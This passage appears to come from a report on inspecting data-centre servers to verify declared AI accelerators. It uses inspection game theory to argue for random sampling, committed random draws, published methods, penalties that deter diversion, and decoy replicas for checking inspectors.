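Differences that the declaration does not show are harder to deal with. Even servers of the same model vary in speed, and an operator who has measured them all could steal the fastest. If speeds have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the fastest 1 per cent are about 8 per cent faster than average. The operator would need 116 of these servers, and the detection probability would fall only from 90 to 88 per cent.

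### Why inspectors should choose at random

Game theory can help inspectors plan against an operator who thinks ahead. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether the other side meets its obligations, and the other side may have an interest in breaking them. They assume that any violator acts strategically, and look for an inspection scheme that ideally makes compliance the better choice.

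In such a game, no fixed choice of servers to inspect works, because whenever inspectors switch to the falsified servers, the operator can falsify different ones instead.

A random draw in which every set of 229 servers is equally likely has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 125 falsified servers, whichever ones the operator chose. No other method of choosing 229 servers can guarantee a higher chance against every choice the operator might make, because any sample of that size misses about 10 per cent of the possible sets of 125.

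Small departures from randomness substantially reduce the probability of detection. Suppose 2,500 servers stand in an inconvenient hall, and inspectors choose each of them half as often as each server elsewhere. An operator who notices this will falsify 125 servers in that hall. The detection probability then falls to about 72 per cent, although the total number of tests is the same.

The operator may suspect that the inspectorate has rigged the draw to reach a server it wants to examine for other reasons. To guard against this, each side could seal a random number in an envelope before the visit. During the visit, they would open both envelopes and feed the sum into a program that picks the servers. Neither side could control the result without knowing the other's number.

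Inspectors have to keep the draw secret until the operator can no longer act on it, but they can publish the method, the sample sizes and the thresholds. An operator who knows these still faces the same 90 per cent chance of detection. *Inspection games* uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it, and argues that this idea applies naturally to inspections. Publication can also help, because a high chance of detection deters only operators who know about it.

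Deterrence also depends on what detection costs the operator. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, names deterrence as the inspector's wish and, if that fails, detection with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Let g be what the operator gains from an undetected diversion, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the detection probability. An operator who cares only about the average outcome will comply if:

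p × L > (1 − p) × g

If p is 0.9, the loss has to exceed only a ninth of the gain. The plan with mostly serial-number sightings had a p of 0.25 against replicas, so the loss would have to exceed three times the gain. A plan that relies on cheap tests can therefore deter only if the penalty is severe. The inspectorate will rarely know g, and a government that sees a military advantage in hidden accelerators may put it very high.

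Inspectors will report clean results year after year if deterrence works, but also if their tests miss every replica. To tell these cases apart, the inspectorate could, with the operator's agreement, place a few replicas of its own among the servers without telling the inspectors, and check whether the inspectors find them.
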